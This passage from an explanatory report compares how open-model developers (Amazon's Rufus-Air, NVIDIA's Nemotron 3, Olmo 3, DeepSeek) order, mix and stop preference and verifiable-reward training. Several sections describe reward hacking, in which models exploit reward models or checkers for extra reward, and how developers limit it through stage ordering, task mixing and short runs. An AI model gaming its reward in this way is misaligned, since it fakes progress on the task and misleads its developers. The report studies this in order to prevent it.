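| Nemotron 3 Super | SFT, RLVR on many tasks, software engineering, RLHF | A reward model trained on public and new human comparisons |
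| Rufus-Air | SFT, reasoning, coding, instructions, three agent stages, RLHF | A public reward model trained on data that people and AI models curated |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that developers working on checkable reasoning and agents often skip preference tuning and start from an "instruct model", one that already answers requests. But the maker of an instruct model has often already tuned it on preferences, so these developers may just be relying on someone else's preference tuning.

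Chang and colleagues order the training stages by how easily a model can exploit each reward. Mathematics and code come first because their checkers are hard to exploit. Preference rewards come last, so the model has less time to exploit them. The instruction-following stage runs early, although an AI judge scores it, because the model already follows instructions well and has little to gain from exploiting the judge.

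*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), by contrast, reports that training on all tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than NVIDIA's earlier method of one stage per task, which often made some capabilities worse. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA trained on 21 environments together, including chat and safety, and found that training on a single one severely reduced performance elsewhere. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the same approach for a later model.

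Olmo's developers similarly found that training only on instructions with checkable constraints made the model better at following them but worse at chat. Training on a mixture that included an AI judge's chat scores preserved both abilities. Training rewards were lower with the mixture than in single-subject runs, but test results were no worse, which suggests that some of the extra reward in the single-subject runs came from exploiting the checker.

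Both approaches limit the influence of an exploitable reward, either by mixing it with other tasks so that it has less influence at any moment or by putting it last so that it has influence for less time. NVIDIA did both with Nemotron 3 Super, using its preference reward model throughout the mixed stage and again in RLHF at the end. No developer has published a comparison of the two approaches on the same model with the same data. Chang and colleagues say that their order worked, but they don't claim it is the best one.

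### When developers use human labels

DeepSeek gives the clearest rule for dividing the work. For tasks without a reliable reward, it had people help create examples for supervised fine-tuning and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. People helped decide what good answers looked like, and the short run gave the model little time to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Other developers reuse old human judgements. Amazon used a public reward model from Skywork and took the 75,815 requests for its RLHF stage from comparisons Anthropic collected in 2022, but it did not train on the choices Anthropic's crowdworkers had made. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 comparisons helped train the reward models for Nemotron 3 Super and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). A single set of about 40,000 comparisons can therefore serve several models, so a project that buys no labels may still depend on human preferences.

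NVIDIA collected new human preferences for Nemotron 3 Super. The reward model also follows written principles, which let the company steer the assistant's behaviour on subjects such as safety and its own identity. A reward model can learn from public comparisons what people generally like in an answer, but not how a particular company wants its assistant to describe itself. This may be one of the better reasons to pay for new judgements.

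Developers' own taste also affects the finished model, through informal judgements that don't count as preference data. Olmo's team capped requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, at 35% of the preference data, joking in a footnote that anyone who had read them for a month would do the same. The team also used "vibe tests", in which developers ask a model a set of questions and read its answers.

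### When they stop

DeepSeek limited preference rewards to 400 steps, and Amazon released the model from iteration 29 of its RLHF run. These counts aren't comparable, because a step or iteration can contain a different number of answers in each project. If DeepSeek's batch size stayed at 512, its 400 steps covered about 205,000 answers, some of them for reasoning problems. If Amazon generated 4,096 answers per iteration, as in its reasoning stage, its 29 iterations covered about 119,000. The two preference stages may therefore have differed less in size than in number of steps.

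With DPO, too, adding more data eventually stops improving some scores. On Olmo 3, scores for chat and logic puzzles rose until the developers had used about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell as more were added. AIME scores were still rising at that point. The team therefore tried several dataset sizes and chose among them by test results, instead of using every pair it had. These pairs required no human time, so a shortage of labels can't explain the limit.

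Developers stop preference training to avoid making the model worse, but they often stop RLVR while it is still helping, because they run out of compute. Olmo's developers released their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after 750 steps of RLVR, then continued to 2,300 and released it again as Olmo 3.1 Think. They stopped there because they ran out of computing time, though scores were still rising. Amazon's coding-agent stage also ended when its compute budget ran out.

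To know when to stop RLHF, developers need a measure that is independent of the reward model. Amazon scored its model's answers to ArenaHard requests every five steps during RLHF, but it used the same Skywork reward model that was training the model, so this check can't catch the reward model's own mistakes. Amazon also tested mathematics and instruction following, which could catch some of the resulting damage, but not a decline in the quality of ordinary conversation.

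### What they protect

The first things Amazon had to protect from RLHF were coding, science and following instructions. Chang and colleagues report three attempts that went wrong:

- Anthropic's requests noticeably damaged coding and instruction following until the team filtered out examples with empty or broken answers.
- HelpSteer3's more varied requests were hard for the reward model to score. The reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
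- Requests with complex constraints and tasks for agents didn't work, because the reward model couldn't tell reliably whether an answer had met the requirements.

NVIDIA also used HelpSteer3 in the RLHF stage of Nemotron-Cascade 2, but its reward model was about 30 times the size of Amazon's and may have scored the requests more reliably. Amazon's failures suggest that a developer should choose requests the reward model can judge well, even if they are simpler than what users ask.

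With the filtered requests, RLHF raised Rufus-Air's ArenaHard scores from 83.1 to 89.1 for hard requests and from 38.6 to 53.0 for creative writing. The other tests that Amazon tracked during the run moved by at most 1.3 points. Because the run included no reasoning training, it isolates the effect of preference rewards better than R1's last stage does. The results fit the view that these rewards mainly improve open-ended answers, though Amazon had designed the stage to leave other abilities unchanged. The final creative-writing score was still below the 60.3 of GLM-4.5-Air, another company's model built from the same base.

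Developers may limit where they apply preference rewards to protect reasoning. For Nemotron-Cascade 2, NVIDIA used RLHF only in the mode where the model reasons before answering. Also using it in the mode without reasoning slightly improved results on some tests, but hurt instruction following so much that the model couldn't fully regain what it had learned from RLVR.

Developers also try to keep answers short. Amazon noticed that answers had grown longer during SFT and RLVR without becoming much more useful, so it added a length penalty to RLHF. For Olmo 3 Instruct, a version that answers without long reasoning, the team dropped chat pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 tokens. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the team liked the shorter answers and accepted the loss. After RLVR, the concise version also scored better. The team suspects this was because training limited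 answers to about 8,000 tokens, which left a concise model more room to reason.

The KL penalty does less to protect a model's character than its formula suggests. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed change without keeping the model close to its starting behaviour. Olmo's developers removed the penalty from RLVR and saw no over-optimisation. Amazon kept a small penalty for its search agent, whose outputs became much more random without it. A strong penalty for departing from the original model therefore can't be what preserves a persona through these runs.

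### Choosing the version to release

Olmo's developers had to choose between mathematics and chat.

| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion parameters | After SFT | After DPO | After 750 steps of RLVR | After 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (new kinds of constraint) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
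| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The model gained 9.5 points on AlpacaEval from DPO and lost them all during RLVR, even though about a fifth of the requests in the RLVR stage were general chat, many of them scored by an AI judge. The team still released the longer-trained model, prioritising mathematics and instruction following over the best chat score. The loss isn't inevitable, since the 7-billion-parameter version's AlpacaEval score rose slightly during RLVR.

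The team had different priorities for Olmo 3 Instruct. They ran RLVR on two DPO models, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but did better in the vibe test. They then ranked the results by average score and broke ties by giving more weight to tests on which longer answers don't help. Finally, they looked at answer length and tried the models themselves. They also chose the maximum answer length for training partly by trying the models, because some settings had almost the same scores but behaved badly in an internal demonstration.

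Developers therefore choose a model according to its intended use. A reasoning model can lose some chat quality if it solves more problems, while a model for everyday questions has to be pleasant to use. In both cases, a few people read the answers before release because they would immediately notice faults that a benchmark average can hide.

### What closed laboratories leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish test scores and safety evaluations for their leading models, but they generally don't publish the order of training stages, the number of steps or the number of human comparisons. OpenAI didn't give the weight of each reward even in its unusually open account of the April 2025 GPT-4o update.

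Open projects may not be a good guide to these companies. Amazon wanted a recipe that others could reproduce, so it avoided new human labels. A company with hundreds of millions of users has more reason to pay for human labels, and can collect comparisons on its own models' answers. Meta, for example, relied mainly on annotators' preferences to train its social chat model, where conversation is the whole product.

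Open reports also have gaps. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* lists the kinds of SFT data but not the individual datasets, and Chang and colleagues complain that developers disclose least about the details another team would need. Reports of failed runs are especially rare. Amazon's three failures and DeepSeek's plot of falling Codeforces scores are some of the best public evidence of what preference rewards can damage, and the largest companies have probably seen many more failures.
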